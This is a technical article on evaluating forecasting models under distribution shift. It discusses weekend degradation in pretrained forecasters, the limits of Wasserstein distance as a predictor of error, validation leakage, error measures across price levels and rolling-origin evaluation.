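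Chronos-2's error was 67% higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2% higher on Sundays. The length of the look-back window may explain the difference. The window covered 128 hours, less than a week, so from Saturday morning onwards it contained nothing from the previous weekend. By Sunday, it included data from Saturday. The researchers tried only shorter windows, so they did not test this explanation.

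They did test whether a lack of weekend examples could cause such a failure. They trained Graph WaveNet, a traffic network that uses dataset-wide scaling, on three training sets of the same size and measured its weekend error in vehicles per 15 minutes:

| Training data | Weekend error |
|---|---|
| Weekdays only | 29.27 |
| Weekends only | 15.60 |
| Random mixture of both | 15.35 |

The missing weekends, not the amount of data, caused the large error in the first row. This result is direct evidence only for Graph WaveNet. Chronos-2 and TimesFM were trained on many other series, and their training data may have included these sensors.

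Several attempts to improve the weekend forecasts failed. Training on all the weekday data gave weekend errors of 24.67 for Graph WaveNet and 28.96 for DCRNN, another traffic network. The unmodified pretrained models Chronos-2 and TimesFM had errors of 26.14 and 23.82. Normalizing each window separately made Graph WaveNet's weekend forecasts worse.

In another attempt, Bishi and colleagues used test-time adaptation, in which a small module adjusts to each new window. They predicted in advance that it would cut Chronos-2's weekend degradation by at least 10%. The module improved the training objective by 13.1% on weekday validation data but worsened it by 8.3% on weekends, where the absolute error rose from 26.14 to 27.80.

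Shortening the look-back window to 48 hours changed the weekend errors by only about 3%, to 26.80 for Chronos-2 and 23.11 for TimesFM. With a 24-hour window, the errors rose to 29.76 and 33.15.

Choosing a model by date worked better. Using Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends reduced the weekend error to 21.57. Graph WaveNet, trained in the ordinary way on data that included weekends, was still more accurate, with an error of 16.21. Choosing by date requires knowing the condition in advance and having past data for it, and a price rise to a new high meets neither requirement.

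### Why the distance and the error diverged

Chronos-2 and TimesFM are affine equivariant, so adding a constant b to every value adds b to their forecasts and leaves the error unchanged. The Wasserstein-1 distance between the original and shifted values is |b|, which can be arbitrarily large. Rescaling can also produce a large distance. The windows 100, 102, 104 and 400, 408, 416 differ by a factor of four and are 306 apart, but the network receives the same normalized input for both. In the audit, the shifts within each dataset had the same order whether ranked by difference of means or by Wasserstein-1 distance, so the distance mostly measured the change in level, which these models remove when they normalize the input.

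This explains why a large distance can be harmless, but not why forecasts can fail when the distance is small. Removing the level before measuring the distance does not help either. When Bishi and colleagues computed the measures on windows normalized as the models receive them, the correlations were −0.56 for the Wasserstein-1 distance and −0.44 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic.

One likely reason is that these measures pool individual values and ignore their order. The windows 100, 102, 104 and 104, 102, 100 contain the same values, so the distance between them is zero before and after normalization, although one rises and the other falls. Two sine waves of equal height have almost the same distribution of values even if one oscillates twice as fast.

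In *TimeSynth* (2026), a set of tests on synthetic signals, errors in the predicted frequency grew as the test frequencies moved further from the training range. Linear models seemed more stable under these shifts, but they timed the oscillations poorly even without a shift. A model whose error grows little under a shift may therefore have been inaccurate from the start.

### A correlation above 0.60 between separate datasets

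An earlier study, *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance* (Chen, Mehra and colleagues, 2025), reached a more favourable conclusion about the Wasserstein distance. The researchers trained two forecasters, Lag-Llama and PatchTST, from scratch on each of 30 datasets, which covered subjects such as electricity, traffic, weather and web visits, and tested them on every dataset. They reported correlations above 0.60 between the distance and the forecast loss, with and without fine-tuning on the target dataset.

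The figure comes from two training datasets chosen as representative, one of traffic and one of electricity. For a model trained on hourly Uber trips, the correlation was negative.

Two later studies, which share some researchers, found that whether distance predicts forecast error depends on the model and the task. *TSDS-Toolbox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 25 datasets, and *DISC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 46. Both fine-tuned pretrained forecasters on one dataset and tested them on others. The table gives the correlation between Wasserstein distance and forecast error.

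| Forecaster | 25 datasets | 46 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Time-MoE | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Lag-Llama | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Time-MoE, also fine-tuned on the target | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| Lag-Llama, also fine-tuned on the target | – | 0.01 |

No single measure was best in every test. *DISC* also introduced a method that uses known forecast errors to learn how to combine ten measures. On 14 datasets not used for learning or selection, the method's average correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.33 for the Wasserstein distance alone. However, the method must first be trained on forecast errors from many other datasets, and the result comes from a single split of the datasets.

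The positive correlations and the traffic audit can both be right, partly because they use different distances. Chen and colleagues treated each window of 48 steps as a point in 48-dimensional space and summarised each dataset by a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. Their distance is

d² = ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖² + tr(Σ_X + Σ_Y − 2√(Σ_XΣ_Y))

The covariance matrices describe how values at different steps vary together, so this distance can reflect a change in frequency or trend. The Wasserstein-1 distance in the audit compared only individual readings.

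The comparisons also differ because the audit compared conditions within one dataset, while electricity use and web visits are separate datasets with different patterns, noise and predictability. As *DISC* points out, the error on a target dataset partly reflects how hard that dataset is to forecast. If the harder datasets also tend to be farther from the others, distance and error will correlate even if distance itself adds little error.

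Bishi and colleagues suggest that differences in level and scale contribute strongly to the distance between separate datasets. This may be part of the explanation, but Chen and colleagues had already scaled the data to between 0 and 1. Some differences in level would remain after that scaling. If they scaled each dataset as a whole, exchange rates would average about 0.33, while weekly web visits would average below 0.0001 because a few pages had enormous numbers of visits.

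Per-window normalization alone probably does not explain the contrast either. Berthelier and colleagues list PatchTST among the forecasters that adopted it, and PatchTST was one of the two models with a correlation above 0.60.

A developer with one share's history faces a question closer to the audit's, because the training and validation prices come from the same series. The results in *DISC* also give reason for caution. The datasets where single measures worked poorly had smoother windows than those where they worked well, with an average correlation between neighbouring values of 0.84, against 0.56. Daily share prices are usually smoother than either group.

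### Why distance should matter more with dataset-wide scaling

Chronos-2 and TimesFM remove changes in level from their inputs, but a network that uses dataset-wide scaling still receives them, so its errors should depend more on a raw distance. This is an inference from how the networks work, and none of these studies tests it directly.

For a ReLU network with a slope of s, the forecast at a price of x is below persistence by (1 − s)(x − μ), where μ is the training mean. Averaged over validation prices that all lie above the training range, this becomes

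average shortfall = (1 − s) × W₁

With a slope of 0.98 and a distance of 225, the average shortfall is 4.5, and it doubles if the distance doubles. A network whose forecasts stay at the training maximum of 90 has an average shortfall of 185, which grows by 1 for each additional unit of distance.

The distance could therefore help to rank validation periods by forecast error for a single network, provided that all the periods lie above the training range. It could not rank different networks on the same period, because errors of 4.5 and 185 both occur at a distance of 225. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic could not do either, because it is 1 for every period above the training range.

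The closest thing to a test is to compare two sets of results that Berthelier and colleagues report but do not compare. The table gives the energy distance between the training data and later data from the same users, before and after dataset-wide scaling. The last column is PatchTST's squared error under dataset-wide scaling divided by its error under per-window normalization, at the shortest window length.

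| Dataset | Distance, raw data | Distance, scaled data | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.32 | 1.39 | 0.9 |
| Solar | 3.48 | 1.05 | 1.6 |
| Electricity | 7.09 | 0.05 | 2.4 |
| Synthetic | 15.97 | 2.53 | About 350 |

The error ratio rises in the same order as the raw distance, which is consistent with the inference. But four datasets would line up this way by chance one time in 24, and the raw distances depend on each dataset's units. The scaled distances, which describe the network's inputs, have a rank correlation of only 0.2 with the error ratio. Electricity, for example, has the smallest scaled distance but the second-largest error ratio.

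## Finding out whether the price level caused a bad validation score

A network can score badly on high prices because of the price level, because the market has changed, because the network overfitted its training data, or because the error measure grows with the price. A developer can separate most of these causes by changing one thing at a time, such as the price level or the form of the inputs, and comparing the scores. A measured distance between the datasets cannot separate them. The comparisons also require a sound score, and two common practices distort it.

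### When out-of-range prices decide when to stop training

Networks train in epochs, or passes through the training data. With early stopping, the training program computes the validation loss after every epoch and keeps the weights with the lowest loss. These may not be the weights from the last epoch (*Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances*, 2026). Early stopping therefore uses the validation data to choose the model from the versions saved after each epoch (*Don't stop me now*, 2026).

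If all the validation prices are above the training range, their loss depends heavily on how the network continues beyond its data. Take again a network that forecasts 50 + s(x − 50) at a price of x. Suppose that daily moves are 2% of the price and that the validation prices are spread evenly from 150 to 400. The mean squared errors are:

| Slope s | Training prices | Validation prices |
|---|---|---|
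| 0.98 | 1.32 | 54.7 |
| 0.99 | 1.20 | 37.9 |
| 1.00 | 1.16 | 32.3 |
| 1.01 | 1.20 | 37.9 |

If the slope drifts from 1.00 to 1.01 during an epoch, the training loss rises by 3% and the validation loss by 17%. *Which Past Matters?* (2026) trains transformers on share data and stops training when two epochs pass without a lower validation loss. With this rule, a slight drift in slope could end training while the network is still learning useful patterns inside the training range.

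The validation period also has its own trend, which a network may match by luck. Suppose that the horizon is 20 days and the price rises by 10% every 20 days throughout validation. A price of 275 then rises to about 302, and a network with a slope of 1.12 forecasts the same value. Early stopping would select this network over one with a slope of 1. If the price then stopped rising at 400, the selected network would forecast 442.

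Validating on high prices makes sense if prices are likely to stay high, because it favors networks that extrapolate well. It probably helped the LSTMs of Sitaula and Opitz. The winning score is still too optimistic, like any score used to choose a model.

In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured such effects on 2,047 classification datasets without a time order. Reporting the best of ten random starts raised the AUC by 0.045 on average, and using the test data for early stopping raised it by 0.008. The gain from choosing the best start disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 rows. Roth's training and test data came from the same distribution. When prices fall outside the training range, models trained from different random starts also extrapolate differently, so choosing the best one could inflate the score more.

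*Common Mistakes when Applying Computational Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Hurwitz and Marwala, 2012) gives the rule of thumb that a designer who alters a trading system N times needs N + 1 datasets. On a rising series, each new dataset is also at a higher price level than the last, so a worse score on it may come from the higher prices and not from an earlier design choice that scored well by luck.

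Many developers retrain the chosen model before using it. In *Which Past Matters?*, the final model starts again from its saved initial weights and trains for the number of epochs chosen using the validation data. If a developer adds the validation prices to this final training, the network no longer has to extrapolate to them, but the number of epochs still depends on how well an earlier network extrapolated.

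To avoid this, a developer can hold back a block of consecutive dates from inside the training range, leaving a gap on either side so that no window overlaps the training data. The developer then uses the score on this block to decide when to stop training, and uses the later, higher prices only for testing. The drawbacks are that the training set is smaller and the choice of stopping point no longer favours a good slope at high prices.

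### Scaling with a maximum from the future

Fitting the scaler on the whole series makes a network look better prepared for high prices than it is. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) calls this normalization leakage. With min-max scaling, a check for scaled values above 1 then finds nothing, because the scaler's maximum already takes future prices into account.

The leak can also greatly improve the forecasts. The ten-unit LSTM from the earlier example has a scaled output of 5 · tanh(z/5), where z is the scaled price. With standard scaling fitted to the training data, it forecasts 149.8 at a price of 400. With min-max scaling fitted to the whole series, 400 becomes 1, where the curve is still almost straight, and the forecast is about 395. The highest possible forecast rises from 150 to 1,960. These changes come from using the future maximum to set the scale, and the network has learned nothing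 more about high prices.

Studies disagree about how much scaler leakage matters. In Roth's experiments, fitting scalers and similar steps on all the data never raised the AUC by more than 0.005. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with four batches of 60 rows whose means differ. Accuracy was 88.3% with a scaler fitted on all the rows and 82.5% with one fitted on the training part of each split, a difference of 14 errors in 240. Moscovich (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, found that preprocessing fitted on all the data can bias a score in either direction and lead to a worse choice of model.

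Much of the disagreement probably depends on whether the data contain a shift. Without one, the mean of the whole dataset is almost the same as the training mean. In the worked example, if the training set contains 80% of the days, the training mean is 50 and the mean of the whole series is 95, which is above the highest training price.

In *KAN vs LSTM Performance in Time Series Forecasting*, Joy and colleagues (2025) fitted a min-max scaler on all their share data and acknowledge that this may make their results "marginally optimistic". They also shuffled the windows before splitting them, which probably inflated the scores more than the scaler did. They report errors only in scaled units, where an error of 0.01 can look tiny but equals 3.9 on a series that runs from 10 to 400.

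A developer can avoid the leak by fixing a ceiling in advance. Safak (2023), in *Dual-Class Stocks*, forecast the prices of three classes of shares in Kardemir, a Turkish steel company. Safak rejected min-max scaling because it assumes that the range of the validation prices is known, and used this formula instead:

scaled price = x / 100 − 1

The scaling formula assumes that the price will stay below 100 lira, a limit Safak chose because it was far above every training price. *Don't Push the Button!* does not count constants known from the subject matter as leakage. Safak chose the formula to match the range of tanh, from −1 to 1, but prices between 0 and 100 lira scale to values between −1 and 0, and only a price of 200 lira would scale to 1.

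Hurwitz and Marwala had earlier recommended dividing prices by their historical maximum or a slightly larger number, but warned that the system would still be "unlikely to generalise outside of the trained region". In the worked example, a price of 400 becomes 4.4 when divided by 90 and 0.8 when divided by a fixed ceiling of 500. With the higher ceiling, however, the training prices run only from 0.02 to 0.18, so 400 is as far outside the training range as before. The higher ceiling can delay saturation, but it also makes the squared errors on the scaled training prices about 31 times smaller than dividing by 90 does, so training may correct a wrong slope more slowly.

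### Error measures across price levels

If a price typically moves by 1% a day, the move is 0.5 at a price of 50 and 4 at a price of 400. The absolute error of a persistence forecast is therefore eight times as large at the higher price, and its squared error 64 times as large, even though the forecast is no less skilful.

One remedy is to divide the network's mean absolute error by that of persistence on the same days:

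relative error = MAE of the network / MAE of persistence

Hewamalage and colleagues call this measure RelMAE. A value below 1 means that the network was more accurate than persistence. A similar measure, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), divides by the error of persistence on the training data:

MASE = MAE of the network / [ (1/(T − 1)) · Σ |y_t − y_{t−1}| ]

The sum runs from the second of the T training prices through the last. The table shows these measures for persistence and for a forecast of half the true price, assuming training prices were close to 50.

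| Measure | Persistence at 50 | Persistence at 400 | Half the true price at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.5 | 4 | 200 |
| Mean percentage error | 1% | 1% | 50% |
| MASE | 1 | 8 | 400 |
| Relative error | 1 | 1 | 50 |

The MASE of 8 does not by itself show that persistence failed at high prices. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a series changes level just as the test period begins and the model's MASE is above 1 even though it beats the benchmark on the test days. They also write that MASE works on series with trends, but this holds only if daily moves stay roughly the same size in price units.

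Percentage errors account for price moves growing with the price level, but not for changes in volatility. If daily moves increase from 1% to 3% in a boom, the percentage error of a persistence forecast triples, while its relative error (its error divided by that of persistence) stays at 1.

At long horizons, the relative error can overstate a network's skill. During a steep rally, a 20-day persistence forecast is usually far too low, so a network that always predicts a rise can have a relative error well below 1. Adding the average past rise to the persistence forecast gives a fairer benchmark.

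Correlation is unaffected by differences in level and scale, so it can be high even when the errors are very large. For example, a forecast that is always half the true price has a correlation of 1 with the true price. Hewamalage and colleagues show a model whose forecasts are far too high but which scores better on a correlation measure than a more accurate model.

Plots can also mislead. Hurwitz and Marwala show forecasts that seem to follow a share price almost perfectly, but a close-up shows that they mostly repeat the previous day's price. Hurwitz and Marwala recommend judging a forecaster by simulated trading. This tests whether the forecasts are useful, but the profit also depends on the trading rules, so simulated trading is a poor way to find the cause of an error.

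### Tests that separate the price level from other causes

A simple test is to subtract the network's one-day forecast from the latest price and plot the gap against that price. The gap is how far the forecast falls below the persistence forecast, and it excludes the noise of the next day's move. The table gives the gap for three networks: the ReLU network with a slope of 0.98, the LSTM above with its original scaling, and a network that matches persistence up to a price of 90 and forecasts 90 for any higher price.

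| Network | At 80 | At 150 | At 400 | At 400, after dividing by 5 and multiplying back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, slope 0.98 | 0.6 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| LSTM that levels off | 0.9 | 24 | 250 | 4 |
| Flat above 90 | 0 | 60 | 310 | 0 |

If the price level caused the bad score, the gap is small inside the training range and grows above it, in a straight line for the ReLU network and more steeply for the other two. A network that has learned an outdated pattern would make a different kind of error, such as forecasting too low after every run of rises, whatever the price.

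This plot needs no knowledge of later prices, so a developer can make it with invented windows before the market reaches a new high. For the same reason, it can't show whether the network was wrong to depart from persistence. Plotting the signed error (the true price minus the forecast) against the price can show this, but it takes more data because of the daily noise. Price and date also rise together in a long rally, so an error that grows with the price may come from a gradual change in the market. If the price later falls back to 80 and the errors shrink again, the price level is the more likely cause.

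The last column of the table comes from a more direct test. The developer divides the validation prices by 5, runs the network on the divided window, and multiplies the forecast by 5. The division moves the prices from 150–400 to 30–80, inside the training range. If the price level caused the bad score, the relative error should drop to about its in-range value. The LSTM's forecast at a price of 400 would rise from 149.8 to about 396.

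The test assumes that percentage moves follow the same rule at both price levels. Prices and moving averages both need to be divided, but trading volume stays the same and can remain outside its training range. If the error stays high, the market may have changed, or the window may contain unusually large percentage moves, which division doesn't change. The network may also have been poor all along, since multiplying its forecasts back by 5 turns an in-range error of 1 into an error of 5. If a forecaster normalizes each window, dividing the inputs and multiplying the forecast back should reproduce the original forecast, so the test can't improve its score.

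The developer can also run the test in reverse by taking low-priced windows that the network did not train on and multiplying them, and the prices that followed, by 5. This changes the price level but not the market behaviour. The error of persistence grows exactly fivefold, so its relative error stays the same. If the network's relative error rises from 1 to 3, the higher level alone is enough to cause serious harm, though other changes in the real validation period may add to the error. None of the price studies described earlier ran this test.

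A third approach is to train the same network on log returns and convert its forecasts back to prices. If the price level caused the bad score, the relative error on high prices should fall to about 1, as it did for Elliot and Hsu when they replaced prices with daily changes. But a constant forecast of zero return would also score 1. Training on returns also changes how much each day counts in the loss, so the comparison should include several random starts of each version and a test on prices within the training range. If switching to returns reduces the relative error from 2 to 1 on high prices but only from 1.05 to 1 within the range, the level is probably responsible. If the in-range error also falls from 2 to 1, the network trained on prices was inaccurate within the range too.

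Finally, the developer can score in-range and out-of-range validation forecasts separately. A forecast is out of range if any price in its window or horizon is outside the training range. A relative error near 1 for the in-range forecasts and well above 1 for the others suggests that the price level caused the bad score. However, the two groups come from different dates, and a hundred out-of-range forecasts may all come from one rally, so they provide less evidence than a hundred independent forecasts would. If the price never returns to the training range, as in the worked example, there are no in-range validation forecasts, and the developer has to use the held-back block of training dates instead. The developer could also retrain the model on a set of the same size that includes some high prices, a check similar to the weekend comparison by Bishi and colleagues.

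### Rolling-origin evaluation

A single split tests a network at only one stage of a price rise. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that the result may depend on patterns specific to that period. In rolling-origin evaluation, the developer repeats the test from several origins. An origin is the last date whose price the model may use. After each test, or fold, the developer moves the origin forward and adds the tested prices to the training data.

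This example uses 20 monthly prices. The first four, 20, 35, 50 and 40, form the first training set. Each fold tests one-month-ahead forecasts for the next four months. The network repeats the latest price but cannot forecast above the highest price in its training set. The developer retrains it before every fold.

| Fold | Training months | Highest training price | Test prices | Out-of-range share | Persistence error | Network error | Relative error |
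|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–4 | 50 | 45, 60, 75, 90 | 75% | 12.5 | 21.3 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1–8 | 90 | 80, 70, 60, 85 | 0% | 13.8 | 13.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1–12 | 90 | 88, 110, 130, 150 | 75% | 16.3 | 31.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1–16 | 150 | 160, 220, 300, 400 | 100% | 62.5 | 120 | 1.9 |

The out-of-range share here is the fraction of test prices above the highest training price. In fold 3, the network's forecasts are 85, 88, 90 and 90, and its errors are 3, 22, 40 and 60.

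A developer who tested only on the second fold would conclude that the network was as good as persistence. Over all four folds, the relative error is near 1 when no price is out of range and well above 1 otherwise. Fold 4 has a higher out-of-range share than fold 3 but the same relative error, so the share does not determine the size of the error. Fold 4 contributes 64% of the network's total absolute error because its prices are highest. Averaging the relative errors instead gives each fold equal weight. A real test would need far more than four forecasts per fold.

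This example uses an expanding window, which keeps all earlier prices. A rolling window instead drops the oldest prices to keep the training set at a fixed length, which can narrow the training range. If the training set held only the latest four months, the highest training price before fold 3 would be 85, and the out-of-range share would rise from 75% to 100%.

Safak compared a fixed training set of 5,282 days with short rolling ones, testing LSTMs on the last 300 days. For one class of shares, with four past prices as inputs, the root mean squared errors were:

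| Training data | Error in lira |
|---|---|
| First 5,282 days | 0.82 |
| Latest 5 days | 0.74 |
| Latest 10 days | 0.90 |
| Latest 20 days | 1.16 |
| Latest 50 days | 1.47 |

Safak concludes that rolling training sets give better forecasts, but in the table only the shortest rolling set beat the fixed set. This would happen if the networks mostly predicted the average of their training prices, since that average lags further behind a moving price as the window gets longer. The table contains only LSTMs, so it does not show whether any of them beat persistence.

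The developer must refit the scaler for each fold, using only prices up to that fold's forecast origin, and keep later prices out of the training pairs. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* measured the leak caused by creating windows before splitting the data, using an LSTM on daily temperatures. In ten-fold cross-validation, where training data can come from after the test dates, the leak made the error look as much as 20.5% smaller (2.30 instead of 2.89). With a single split in date order, the difference was typically below 5%.

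Hewamalage and colleagues generally recommend rolling-origin evaluation for series whose behaviour changes over time. They mention experiments by Cerqueira and colleagues in which evaluation methods that kept the time order worked best on such series. But Hewamalage and colleagues object that the models in those experiments did nothing to handle the changes, and that comparing settings has limited value if every model is poor. They also warn that even rolling-origin evaluation will greatly underestimate future errors if a sudden change in level occurs only after the last fold.

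The developer must also decide how many past folds to average. Recent folds resemble current conditions more closely, but older ones add data. Han, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift*, bound the error of an average over the latest k periods by a sum of two terms:

error of the average ≤ φ(k) + ψ(k)

Here φ is the largest difference between a model's expected loss now and in any of those periods, and ψ is the uncertainty from limited data. A longer window can increase φ but usually reduces ψ. If there is one observation per period and the expected loss changes by at most Δ each time, the best window length is proportional to Δ^(−2/3). If Δ is eight times as large, the best window is a quarter as long.

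The true rate of change is unknown, so Han and colleagues' method estimates both terms from the data and chooses k automatically. It compares two models by averaging the difference between their losses. If the price is rising, the developer should first divide the losses by a measure of typical moves at the time. Otherwise, errors that grow with the price would look like a change in the models' accuracy, and the method might discard useful older folds. The guarantee also assumes independent observations and losses within a known range. Forecasts from overlapping price windows aren't independent, and raw errors have no known range when the price has no upper limit.
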